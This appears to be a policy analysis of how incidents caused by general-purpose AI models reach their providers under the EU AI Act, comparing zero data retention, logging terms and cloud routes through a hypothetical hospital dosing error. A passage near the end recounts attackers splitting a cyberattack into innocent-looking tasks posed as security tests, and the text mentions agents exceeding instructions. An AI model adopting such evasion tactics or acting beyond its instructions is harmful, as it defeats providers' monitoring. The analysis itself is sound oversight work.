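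Probably no report has yet gone from a software firm through a national authority to the AI Office under Article 73, because almost no firm has to report to a national authority under that article until December 2027. The incident reports that the Commission is known to have received in 2026, such as OpenAI's on the Hugging Face intrusion, came directly from model providers. They show that the AI Office can receive reports, but not whether national authorities pass them on.

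### Complaints and tip-offs

People and companies can also contact the AI Office directly through three channels for suspected breaches of the law.

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | Breaches concerning AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream providers' channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build systems on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model provider | No |
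| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a model provider, or to a provider of systems that the AI Office supervises | Suspected breaches that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust | Yes |

The patient's family could not use the complaints tool for the letter assistant, because a national authority supervises that system. If they tried, the AI Office might forward the complaint to that authority, as Help Net Security explains. A family harmed by a chatbot could use the tool if the chatbot's developer also made the model, but that developer already has a duty to monitor the product.

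The software firm could use the downstream providers' channel, but it would have to accuse the model provider of breaking the law. A wrong dose alone is not a breach by the model provider. The firm might argue that the provider knew its model confused milligrams with micrograms and left this out of the documentation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) includes incident reporting among the duties covered, so the firm could also complain that the provider had failed to report the death. But a provider that has never heard of the death has probably not broken the duty to report it.

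Such a complaint would identify the model provider, which the draft form for high-risk systems apparently does not require. Article 89(2) requires the firm to give the provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned and its reasons for suspecting a breach. The firm must also identify itself and explain why it counts as a downstream provider. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially. According to Mondaq (2026), a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry. Still, few firms are likely to accuse a company whose model their product depends on, especially if the complaint would reveal their own mistakes.

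The whistleblower tool removes part of that fear. People can report anonymously through a secure inbox, follow the report's progress and answer questions. An engineer at a model provider could use it after seeing colleagues ignore customers' reports of wrong doses. An employee of the software firm may not be eligible, because the AI Office does not supervise that firm's product. But the Commission describes eligibility more loosely, as a professional connection to "providers or deployers", so the employee might still try. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, including through other channels.

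### Alerts from the scientific panel

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model.

The alert must name the provider's point of contact and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It may include information the panel has gathered itself. Once the AI Office has informed the AI Board, the Commission may, but need not, use its powers to examine the matter.

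A single wrong dose in a hospital would not meet the first ground, but wrong doses involving ten products in five countries might, because the problem would no longer be local. The panel would first have to discover the pattern, and Article 90 does not give it access to the incident notices that national authorities send to the Commission. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a model provider when the panel needs it for its work, but a provider that has not heard of the incidents cannot report them.

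National authorities can also consult the panel's experts, and the 2026 amendment aligned the fees for this with those the Commission pays. An authority that suspected a fault in the model could therefore get technical help, and the experts might connect its case with others. Legal and press accounts of the AI Office's first enforcement steps do not mention a qualified alert.

### From the AI Office to the model provider

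Once the AI Office knows about the incident, it still has to raise it with the model provider, which it can do informally. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool in a published FAQ. The AI Office said these talks would continue after August 2026 and might intensify. An official could mention the wrong doses in such a meeting, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether this had happened.

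The RubyGems case comes closest to a real example, because the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI even though the company had filed no formal report. However, OpenAI's own agents were involved, and it is unclear whether the company first heard of the matter from the AI Office.

Under Article 91, the Commission may formally request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the AI Office asked what a provider had done about dosage errors in patient letters, the provider would learn of the problem from the question. If the Office also named the death and the model, the provider would probably be "aware" in the sense of the Code, and its ten days to report would begin. The report would still be useful even though the authority already knew about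 the death, because the provider would have to analyse the cause and consider a correction for every customer.

The AI Office can go further under Article 92 and evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It may do this to judge compliance when the information it has received under Article 91 is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). With access to the model, its staff could send it thousands of invented medication notes and count the wrong doses. The provider would then have a measured error rate to work on, instead of one disputed letter.

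### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within weeks of receiving its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer who acts for model providers, gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, since *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone to more than 30 companies. The later date may come from the Commission's publicity, as Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

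Only some of these companies received the question about monitoring. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received requests on safety, and about 20 received requests on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq reports more than 30 for the copyright requests alone. Virkkunen's figures seem more reliable because she is the commissioner responsible, and they add up to roughly the total that Borak reported.

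She also named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

The safety requests covered four subjects, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026):

- protection of the models and their physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
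- the access that companies give to outside evaluators;
- what companies do with the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how companies monitor the use of their models after release.

The last question is directly relevant to incidents in other companies' products, because a full answer would have to explain what the provider can learn about use through its customers' software. It is not public whether the AI Office asked about that specifically, or what the companies answered. The other questions suggest that security was the main concern, so officials could have received ten detailed answers about misuse and theft without learning how any provider would hear of an incident such as a wrong dose.

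The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that answering was optional. Under the amended rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but can be fined for an incorrect answer. However, Mondaq warns that model providers can be fined for ignoring requests under Article 91, and the Rhein-Zeitung report describes the requests to Chinese firms as binding.

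### Staff, confidentiality and the missing duty to warn

Every national authority may eventually forward every serious incident to the AI Office, which is still growing. According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), the additional 38 staff are to monitor companies ranging from new firms to the American and Chinese giants. The amended Act provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure, but gives no number. The AI Office can recover costs from companies that break the rules for the systems it supervises, but this would not pay for sorting notices about other companies' products.

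Sorting the notices might be manageable. If national authorities forwarded 200 notices a month, and an official needed half a day to read each one and compare it with earlier cases, the work would take 100 working days a month, or about five full-time staff. Both figures are invented, and the real number of notices could be much higher. Investigating the patterns would also take more time and skill than finding them.

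Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, request only data that is "strictly necessary", and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. An authority that collected logs to correct one letter assistant might have to delete them after the correction, before a similar case arrived from another country. It could argue that it still needed them to detect risks early, which the European Commission's consultation notice *AI Act* (2025) lists as an aim of Article 73.

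Confidentiality is a weaker reason for telling the model provider nothing. Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office could describe the error and the kind of product without naming the software firm or the hospital. That would protect the firm from suspension but make it harder for the provider to find the relevant records. The provider might also need the letter itself to reproduce the error, in which case the AI Office would have to ask the firm's permission or find a legal ground for disclosure.

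The hub's most serious weakness is that none of these articles obliges an authority to warn the model provider. National authorities must notify the Commission, and the AI Office must forward certain reports to national authorities and tell them what it decides about their requests. Authorities can choose whether to use their powers over companies. In medicines, by contrast, the authority enters a reported reaction in a database where the drug's manufacturer can see it.

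The AI Office would probably contact a provider about a death it knew was linked to the provider's model. It is less likely to contact one about a minor error that has appeared in three unrelated products, when officials have more urgent cases and no deadline. It could regularly send each provider a summary of incidents involving its models, with the customers' names removed. Article 78(4) seems to allow this, but the AI Office could do it only if the reports it received named the model.

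## The view that customers' data should stay out of the provider's sight

Monitoring by the provider, reporting clauses, a legal duty and a public hub would all give the model provider more information about other companies' products, but many of its business customers want it to have less. They worry about the text their staff enter into the model every day, nearly all of which is unrelated to any incident. A customer can hold this view and still think that somebody should tell the provider about a serious incident, such as a patient's death.

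### Why customers want the provider to see less

Professional secrecy is probably the strongest reason to keep customers' data out of the provider's sight. In the hospital example, each doctor's note sent to the letter assistant contains a patient's name, illness and medication. Under section 203 of the German Criminal Code, doctors and lawyers commit an offence if they disclose a patient's or client's secret without authority. They may use outside service providers, but may reveal only what the service requires and must bind the provider to secrecy. A hospital's lawyers could reasonably doubt that writing a letter requires the model provider to keep the note for a month.

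According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many customers work under rules that limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should check suspicious activity, but wanted that person to be one of their own employees.

Companies also have trade secrets, and EU law protects a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The software firm's instructions to the model may be much of what the firm sells, and the model provider could launch a competing assistant. Anthropic says that it has never trained its models on business customers' data without permission. The firm has to trust that statement, which it would not need to do if the provider did not hold its data.

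Thieves can also steal stored text, and courts and governments can demand it. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the company stores it in Europe. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because it had no logs of theirs.

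Several customers have publicly supported this view. Sunil Agrawal, head of security at the workplace-search company Glean, said that "Enterprise AI adoption depends solely on customer control of data", as quoted in ContentGrip's *Can zero-retention AI still catch harmful use?*. Zach Powers, head of security at Abridge, which makes software for doctors, called the protection of sensitive data fundamental to earning the trust of clinicians and patients, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). Wells Fargo, an American bank, welcomed an arrangement that keeps its logs in its own environment and under its own encryption keys.

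Most of these statements come from sellers' announcements, and the people quoted work mainly for American companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the customers who advised Anthropic were a self-selected group of large buyers. This evidence doesn't show how many European hospitals or banks would refuse to use a model whose provider kept their data. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of demand, since it required retention for its most capable models in June 2026 and had largely given way by November.

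There is also a safety argument for limiting data retention. A hospital that cannot accept retention may choose an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where the provider sees nothing. A strict retention requirement could therefore leave model providers knowing less about harm.

### What zero data retention means

When the software firm sends a doctor's note through an API, the provider's server decrypts it and loads it into memory. The model writes the letter there, and the server sends it back. Under its default terms, OpenAI then keeps a copy of both texts in a log for up to 30 days to look for abuse. According to IntuitionLabs, the log also contains the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "possible cyberattack".

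With zero data retention, the provider doesn't log customers' texts and keeps them on its servers only while the model and the classifiers process them.

Providers still keep some information. A provider that charges by the amount of text needs to keep a count for billing. Providers may also keep classifier results, because they use them to decide whether to restrict an account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and reviews them manually, because US law requires it to report them. A legal order can also stop a provider from deleting the data it holds.

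Customers need the provider's approval for zero data retention. OpenAI offers it to "eligible API customers", along with a milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. In January 2026, OpenAI began requiring one of the two for processing US health data through its API (OpenAI, 2026). Consumer accounts do not qualify, so a nurse who drafts a letter in a free chatbot account gets neither protection.

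Features that work by storing text are another exception. OpenAI's list of services approved for US health data includes saved conversation threads and searchable document stores, and customers may use the listed services "even if data is retained". A software firm with zero data retention could therefore still have a hospital's dosing guidelines in a document store on OpenAI's servers.

### Tighter terms for the newest models

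On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention as the normal option for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The terms for older models did not change, and Anthropic did not extend the requirement to the latest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

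Anthropic's reason for the policy was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Someone using a stolen password can also look like an ordinary customer in any single request. As Help Net Security observed, Anthropic has not explained why it needs exactly 30 days. The company expected the policy to be unpopular and commercially risky, "especially if competitors do not follow" (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)).

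OpenAI did not follow, and in August it promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The text stays with the customer or, in a version still in development in August, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

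OpenAI's promise has an exception. In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to end zero data retention for particular customers' use of particular models after written notice. It would then keep their text in encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it. This seems to imply that OpenAI could read the logs if it had to.

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. The customer must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but can do so in its own cloud storage. Software scans them from time to time, and the customer gets a detailed alert. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related text, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Until eligible customers can switch, Anthropic may grant them zero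 data retention even for the Fable models, according to its *Covered Models*.

Cloud platforms add their own conditions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Fable 5 on its Bedrock platform only to customers who allow it to retain data and share it with the model provider. Anthropic says that data retained on Bedrock stays with AWS, so customers appear to permit more sharing than takes place.

| Arrangement in late 2026 | Who stores the text | What the model provider can see |
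|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Category and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic, standard terms for Fable models | Anthropic or the cloud platform, for 30 days | Flagged text, through a small set of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer, for 30 days | An alert without the text |
| Amazon Bedrock, Fable 5 under standard terms | Amazon | Whatever the customer's permission and the model provider's requirements allow |

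Anthropic and OpenAI agree that checking one request at a time is not enough. They differed mainly over who should hold the evidence. In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert (CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026)). Anthropic's new system has since moved it much closer to OpenAI's position.

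### When the news arrives after the record has gone

If the hospital and the software firm need three months to trace the fatal dose to the model, the provider will have no copy of the letter under either zero data retention or Anthropic's standard terms, whose 30-day retention period would have ended two months earlier. With the chain of three contracts and ten-day deadlines, the news arrives on day 35, five days too late. With three-day deadlines it arrives on day 14, and a provider that keeps text for 30 days could still find the letter. The choice between zero and 30 days of retention therefore matters mostly for incidents that people notice and report quickly.

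Without the text, the provider cannot check whether the doctor's note already contained the wrong dose or whether the firm's instructions confused the model. It can send the model similar notes, but if the error occurs once in 10,000 letters, 50 attempts have only about a 0.5% chance of reproducing it. The provider also cannot search other customers' letters for the same mistake, which no software firm could do and which might prevent another death.

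If the billing data lists individual requests, it could still show that the firm's account used a particular version of the model at the minute the hospital's file gives for the letter, but it would not show what the model wrote.

Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. In the hospital example, that customer is the software firm, which may have promised the hospital not to keep patients' data either. Anthropic allows some products built on its models to extend zero data retention to their own business customers. If the firm had made such a promise, the letter would remain in the patient's file, but the doctor's note, the firm's instructions or the model's settings might not be kept.

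### What could replace the provider's logs

A provider can run a classifier on the text while it is in memory during the request and keep only the result. Today's classifiers look mainly for misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for agents that exceed their instructions. A wrong dose in an otherwise ordinary letter would not trigger them. A provider could build a check for this error, for instance by comparing the units in the doctor's note with those in the letter.

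Such a check would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one letter in 10,000 contains a unit error, and that the check catches 90% of these errors but also flags 0.1% of correct letters. In a million letters it would flag 90 errors and about 1,000 correct letters, so about one alert in twelve would be real. The customer could tell which alerts were real, but the provider couldn't without the text.

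The same alerts are more useful when counted across many letters. If an update to the model tripled the error rate, alerts per million letters would rise from about 1,090 to about 1,270. Chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 100, so the provider could tell that it had good reason to investigate without reading any patient's letter. The method needs a large volume of similar letters and a check designed to detect the error in question, and it can't help explain a single death.

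If the customer keeps the logs, the exact text is preserved, and the customer can show the provider one transcript without opening the rest. Anthropic's system already creates "Safety Cases", which contain no prompts or responses (Help Net Security, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026) but include the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts so that the customer can find them. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. This is close to the report to the provider that ordinary contracts lack, but it begins with an automated alert about misuse, which a death in a hospital would not trigger.

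The weakness of this view is that the company with the most to lose from an investigation holds the evidence. A software firm that fears liability could let the log expire.

A provider could store customers' text in encrypted form that can be opened only after an incident. OpenAI's option with customer-held keys comes close to this. The provider's servers hold the text, but its staff cannot read it unless the customer chooses to share it. The customer's refusal would block an investigation, just as it would if the logs were on the customer's own servers. To avoid this, the key could be split so that any two of three parties can open a record together. If the customer, the model provider and an independent trustee each held a part, the provider and the trustee could open a single transcript after a death even if the customer objected. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement includes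 such a scheme, and customers who want sole control of their data would probably resist it.

OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, a system that would hide more from the company by keeping prompts and answers encrypted during processing inside isolated hardware. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), the security of that hardware can be independently verified. In late November the system was available only to a small group of customers, and OpenAI had not given a date for a wider launch. Safety checks could in principle run inside the same hardware and release only their results. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, lists incidents and appeals among the challenges of these designs.

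### Can providers still meet the Code?

The wording of the Code of Practice leaves room for zero data retention. Most of the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5 don't need the customer's text, and neither does the review of outside sources under Measure 9.1. One of the methods in Measure 3.5 is privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis of a model's inputs and outputs, which fits the new systems at OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well.

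The root cause analysis in the final report is harder, because it has to cover the inputs and outputs as far as the signatory knows them. If the software firm hands over its log, the provider can write the analysis. If nobody kept the inputs and outputs, a report that gives the cause as unknown might satisfy the Code, but the AI Office would learn little from it, and the provider would not know what to correct.

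The AI Office could object that a provider which sells zero data retention has chosen not to know about incidents. The provider could reply that customers have lawful reasons to want it, and that data protection law discourages unnecessary storage. Those are fair reasons for the provider to keep no copy, but not for the customer to be free to keep none.

A provider could require customers to keep their text as a condition of its approval. Anthropic's new system already requires them to keep it for 30 days. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep their logs for six months. If a provider set the same period, the hospital letter would still exist after three months. The provider could also require the customer to release the relevant transcript for the investigation, as far as data protection law allows.

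The developers' unpublished answers to the AI Office's August questions may already explain how they monitor use by customers whose text they never keep.

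## What a provider can see in its own products, through an API and through a cloud platform

How many incidents a provider can find by itself depends on what information reaches it, which varies with how people access the model. A nurse might have drafted the hospital's letter in the provider's own chatbot, or it might have come from a letter assistant whose maker buys access to the model through the provider's API or a cloud platform. The letter could be worded identically in all three cases.

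The table compares the routes under standard terms, without zero data retention. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives the model. A tool call is the model's request to use another program, such as a patient database.

| What could reach the provider | Own product | API | Cloud platform, usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the user | The account holder | The customer company; the end user at most as a code | At most usage data about the customer company |
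| Conversation | All of it, until the user deletes it | Each request and answer, usually for up to 30 days | Stays with the platform |
| System prompt | The provider wrote it | Arrives with the request | Stays with the platform |
| Tool calls | The call and usually the result | The call, and any result the customer's software sends back | Stay with the platform |
| User complaints | Come directly | Go to the customer company | Go to the customer company |
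| Real-world outcome | Only if the user mentions it | Rarely | No |

### The provider's own product

A nurse who uses the chatbot has an account, so the provider has contact details and a history of earlier chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a consumer deletes disappears from the history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days. If the nurse deletes nothing, the letter may still be there three months later, when the hospital works out what went wrong.

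The history can also contain the outcome. The nurse might return the next day and type that the patient had collapsed after taking the tablets. The provider would then have the error and the harm in one record, but a person or a program would still have to notice them.

Users can complain without leaving the product. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a five-year retention period for feedback that customers send through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or in bug reports, so a complaint about a wrong dose would outlast most other records. It might be hard to find, though. As an invented example, suppose the chatbot writes a million medication letters, 100 contain a wrong dose, users notice 50 of these, and five users press the thumbs-down button. If users dislike 1% of all letters for any reason, the provider receives 10,000 complaints, and one in 2,000 concerns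 a wrong dose. A provider would need some way to sort complaints by severity before they were of much use.

Providers can also analyse conversations in bulk. A program, often another AI model, labels a large sample by subject or risk, and staff study the totals instead of reading the chats. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate from this kind of analysis that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people if 800 million use the product each week. The figure depends on what OpenAI's classifiers count as an explicit sign. It also measures warning signs rather than deaths, and when a user stops writing, the chats do not show whether they died or cancelled their subscription.

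Aggregate analysis could also help detect dosage errors. A provider could count how often people in medical chats come back to say an answer was wrong, and check whether the number rises after a model update. This would miss errors that nobody noticed.

### What an API request contains

A model does not carry information over from one request to the next, so the customer's software usually has to send everything the model needs each time. For the letter assistant, that means the software firm's system prompt, the doctor's note and any patient data. The provider therefore receives quite a lot of text, but it has much less information about the people involved because the account belongs to the software firm.

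OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that developers add a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a code for one end user, which the developer makes by scrambling a username or email address. It lets OpenAI connect requests from the same person without learning who the person is. In the hospital example, the code would stand for a nurse or doctor, because the patient never uses the software.

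The provider also does not see what people do with the answer. A doctor might correct the dose in a drafted letter before sending it, or change a correct dose to a wrong one, and the provider would have only the draft.

The same is true of many tool calls. If the model requests a patient's weight, the software firm's program looks it up and sends the number back in the next request. The provider can see that the program returned 7 kg, but not that the hospital's record has 70 kg. An agent's command to delete a database would be in the log, but the provider might never learn whether the customer's software carried it out or whether a backup existed. OpenAI warns that when the model uses an outside service directly, the service's own retention rules apply to the data it receives.

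In September 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of two of these routes, using about a million conversations from its Claude apps and about a million transcripts from its own API. Customers handed over whole tasks, with little back-and-forth, in 77% of the API transcripts and about half of the app conversations. The study examined economic use, not harm, but it suggests that a provider has fewer chances to see a user object to an answer in API traffic.

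Complaints about the letter assistant go to the software firm. OpenAI advises developers to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a person monitor it. It does not advise developers to pass serious reports on to OpenAI, although they can send safety and security issues to its vulnerability disclosure programme.

### How long API records last

Standard retention rules suit investigations of misuse better than investigations of accidents. OpenAI usually keeps data for 30 days, but can keep it longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic also keeps ordinary API text for 30 days by default. If its classifiers flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

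After three months, a request for help making a poison could still be on file, but a letter with the wrong dose would be gone. Keeping requests for help making poison longer makes sense for catching attackers, who may return.

Some of OpenAI's API features store conversations until the customer deletes them, and others store answers for 30 days so that the software can refer back to them. If the software firm used the first kind, the text could still be on OpenAI's servers. The stored text would help only after somebody had connected the death with the letter, because OpenAI keeps it to run the feature, not to search it for harm.

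European customers may be less visible to a provider than American ones. OpenAI offers storage and processing within Europe only to customers that also have zero data retention, Modified Abuse Monitoring or one of two newer controls. All four remove or restrict the text available to OpenAI's reviewers. One of the newer controls, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep and read text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, but ordinary text stays under the stricter terms. When a hospital insists on European processing, OpenAI therefore usually cannot read its supplier's ordinary letters.

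### Who monitors a model sold through a cloud platform

On most cloud platforms, the platform runs the abuse monitoring, and the company that made the model never receives the prompts or answers. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, AWS says it copies the provider's model into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls. The provider cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers.

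Microsoft uses a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. It states that customers' prompts and answers "are NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft's system checks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's text for review, mostly by other AI models and, if necessary, by staff. For deployments in the European Economic Area, those staff are located there. A Microsoft employee could therefore read the doctor's note, but nobody at OpenAI could.

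Claude models on Microsoft's Foundry, the part of Azure that sells AI models, work in almost the opposite way. Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the models itself and is the data processor. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose whether most newer models run on Azure's machines or on Anthropic's. If they choose Azure's, text flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays on Azure for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. The most capable models run only on Anthropic's machines. For a model provider looking for incidents, this route resembles its own API.

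On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon holds the retained data. Customers also reach Claude Platform on AWS through Amazon, but there Anthropic handles the data under the same controls as on its direct API. A hospital that knows only that its supplier "uses Claude on Amazon" can't tell which company might have a copy of the letter.

| Route | Who runs abuse monitoring | Does the text reach the model provider? |
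|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | No |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic runs the model |
| OpenAI and Claude models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | No, under current terms |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Fable and newer OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Google and the model providers | Unclear |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google | Google is the model provider |

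Anthropic's access to Fable 5 traffic on Amazon Bedrock changed during 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when the model launched in June, the sharing permission that Amazon requires from customers sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic, with human review. Three days after the launch, Amazon withdrew the model at Anthropic's request because of a US export control order. Under the current terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon still keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, but its own staff do any human review and it does not share the text with model providers. These newer terms are the better guide, and they agree with Anthropic's own account. For OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag.

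It is less clear what a model provider can see on Google Cloud. For models it calls "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and OpenAI's newest series, Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. In August, Google Cloud wrote that Google ran the tools that analyse these logs. By November, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* stated that "Google and Model Providers" ran them. Customers of Fable 5 must also agree to share the data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's help page states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

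Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the logs without the text leaving Google's storage. Elsewhere, Google Cloud says it can share logs for some of these models with their makers. Anthropic may therefore be able to detect misuse on Google's platform, but the documents don't show that its staff can read a particular letter.

A platform that finds a problem generally contacts its customer. Amazon emails questions to the address on the customer's account and may suspend access if nobody answers. According to AWS, an older version of Amazon's terms also allowed it to compile classifier results and share them with model providers. The current version does not mention this, although separate agreements between the companies may still provide for it. Neither these results nor the usage notifications in Anthropic's older Bedrock terms would have drawn attention to an ordinary medication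 letter.

Large customers can face less monitoring than small ones. Google does not log prompts to most of its own models for abuse monitoring if the customer has a negotiated master agreement. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off human review and has acknowledged that detection "may be less accurate" without it.

European buyers may also prefer the routes on which providers see the least. In InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), several European IT specialists complained that Claude on Foundry had no European processing option. One commenter said that a large Dutch bank banned Anthropic's models there for that reason, and another said that German companies approve OpenAI's models on Azure more easily because Microsoft runs them. These are only social media comments, but they fit the demand for data protection described above.

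### Misuse leaves traces that accidents do not

The strongest published evidence that providers can find harm by themselves concerns deliberate misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025, it disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be doing legitimate security tests. Anthropic said it had detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts.

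Those cases show that a provider can reconstruct a complicated attack from its own records. But they involved Anthropic's own product, where it could see the commands as well as the words, so they provide little evidence of how it would have done if the attackers had worked through another company's software on a cloud platform. A provider's misuse reports also cover only what it caught and decided to publish. Counts of cases by route, and by whether the provider's alert or an outsider's tip came first, would be much better evidence.

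In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse in the preceding months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, and that some cases involved stolen customer credentials. It gave no numbers and was defending its retention policy at the time. But a fraudster's messages contain evidence of the fraud, which an automated search could find.

An accident may leave nothing to find. Whether it does depends on where the error arose.

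- The doctor's note says 0.5 mg and the letter says 5 mg. The contradiction lies within one request, so an automated check of units, as discussed earlier, could detect it.
- The doctor typed 5 mg by mistake and the model copied it. Detecting this would take knowledge of the drug's normal range.
- The dose is normal for an adult, but the patient has kidney disease that the note leaves out. The letter is flawless, and only somebody who knows the patient could see the danger.

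In the last two cases, the provider could store every word for years and still not learn of the death, so it would never ask whether the model contributed to it.

Discrimination may not be visible in any single answer. If the CV-ranking tool gives one woman a low score, there may be a good reason. A provider with thousands of the software firm's requests could compare the scores of men and women with similar experience, but abuse classifiers only check texts against a usage policy. The provider could more easily run the test on invented CVs, which would show bias in its model but not that anyone had missed out on a job because of it.

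Harm caused by AI agents falls between misuse and accidents in how easily a provider can detect it. A command that wipes a live database is easy to spot in a log, and in the provider's own coding tool the user will probably complain in the next message. When the same agent runs inside another company's product, it may receive no reply.

If somebody reports an accident, a request identifier can determine whether the provider finds the record. Each answer from Claude on Foundry carries such identifiers, and Anthropic asks customers to quote them so that its staff can locate a request quickly. It also recommends that customers keep their own logs for at least 30 days. A software firm that saved the identifier with each letter could point to the exact request. On Bedrock, Amazon would have to do the search, and for most models it would have kept no text.

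The final table shows which incidents a provider could plausibly discover without anyone telling it. The entries are judgements based on the terms and cases above, not measured detection rates. Claude on Foundry belongs in the API column.

| Serious incident | Provider's own product | API, standard terms | Platform that runs the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure with the model's help | Good chance, if the attacker leaves a pattern over many requests | Fair chance; lower if the attacker works through another firm's product | Platform might detect it; provider probably not |
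| Agent destroys data or property | Fair chance, from its commands and the user's reaction | Commands visible, damage often not | Unlikely |
| Suicide after long chatbot conversations | Warning signs visible, the death not | Some warning signs, often without a link between conversations | Unlikely |
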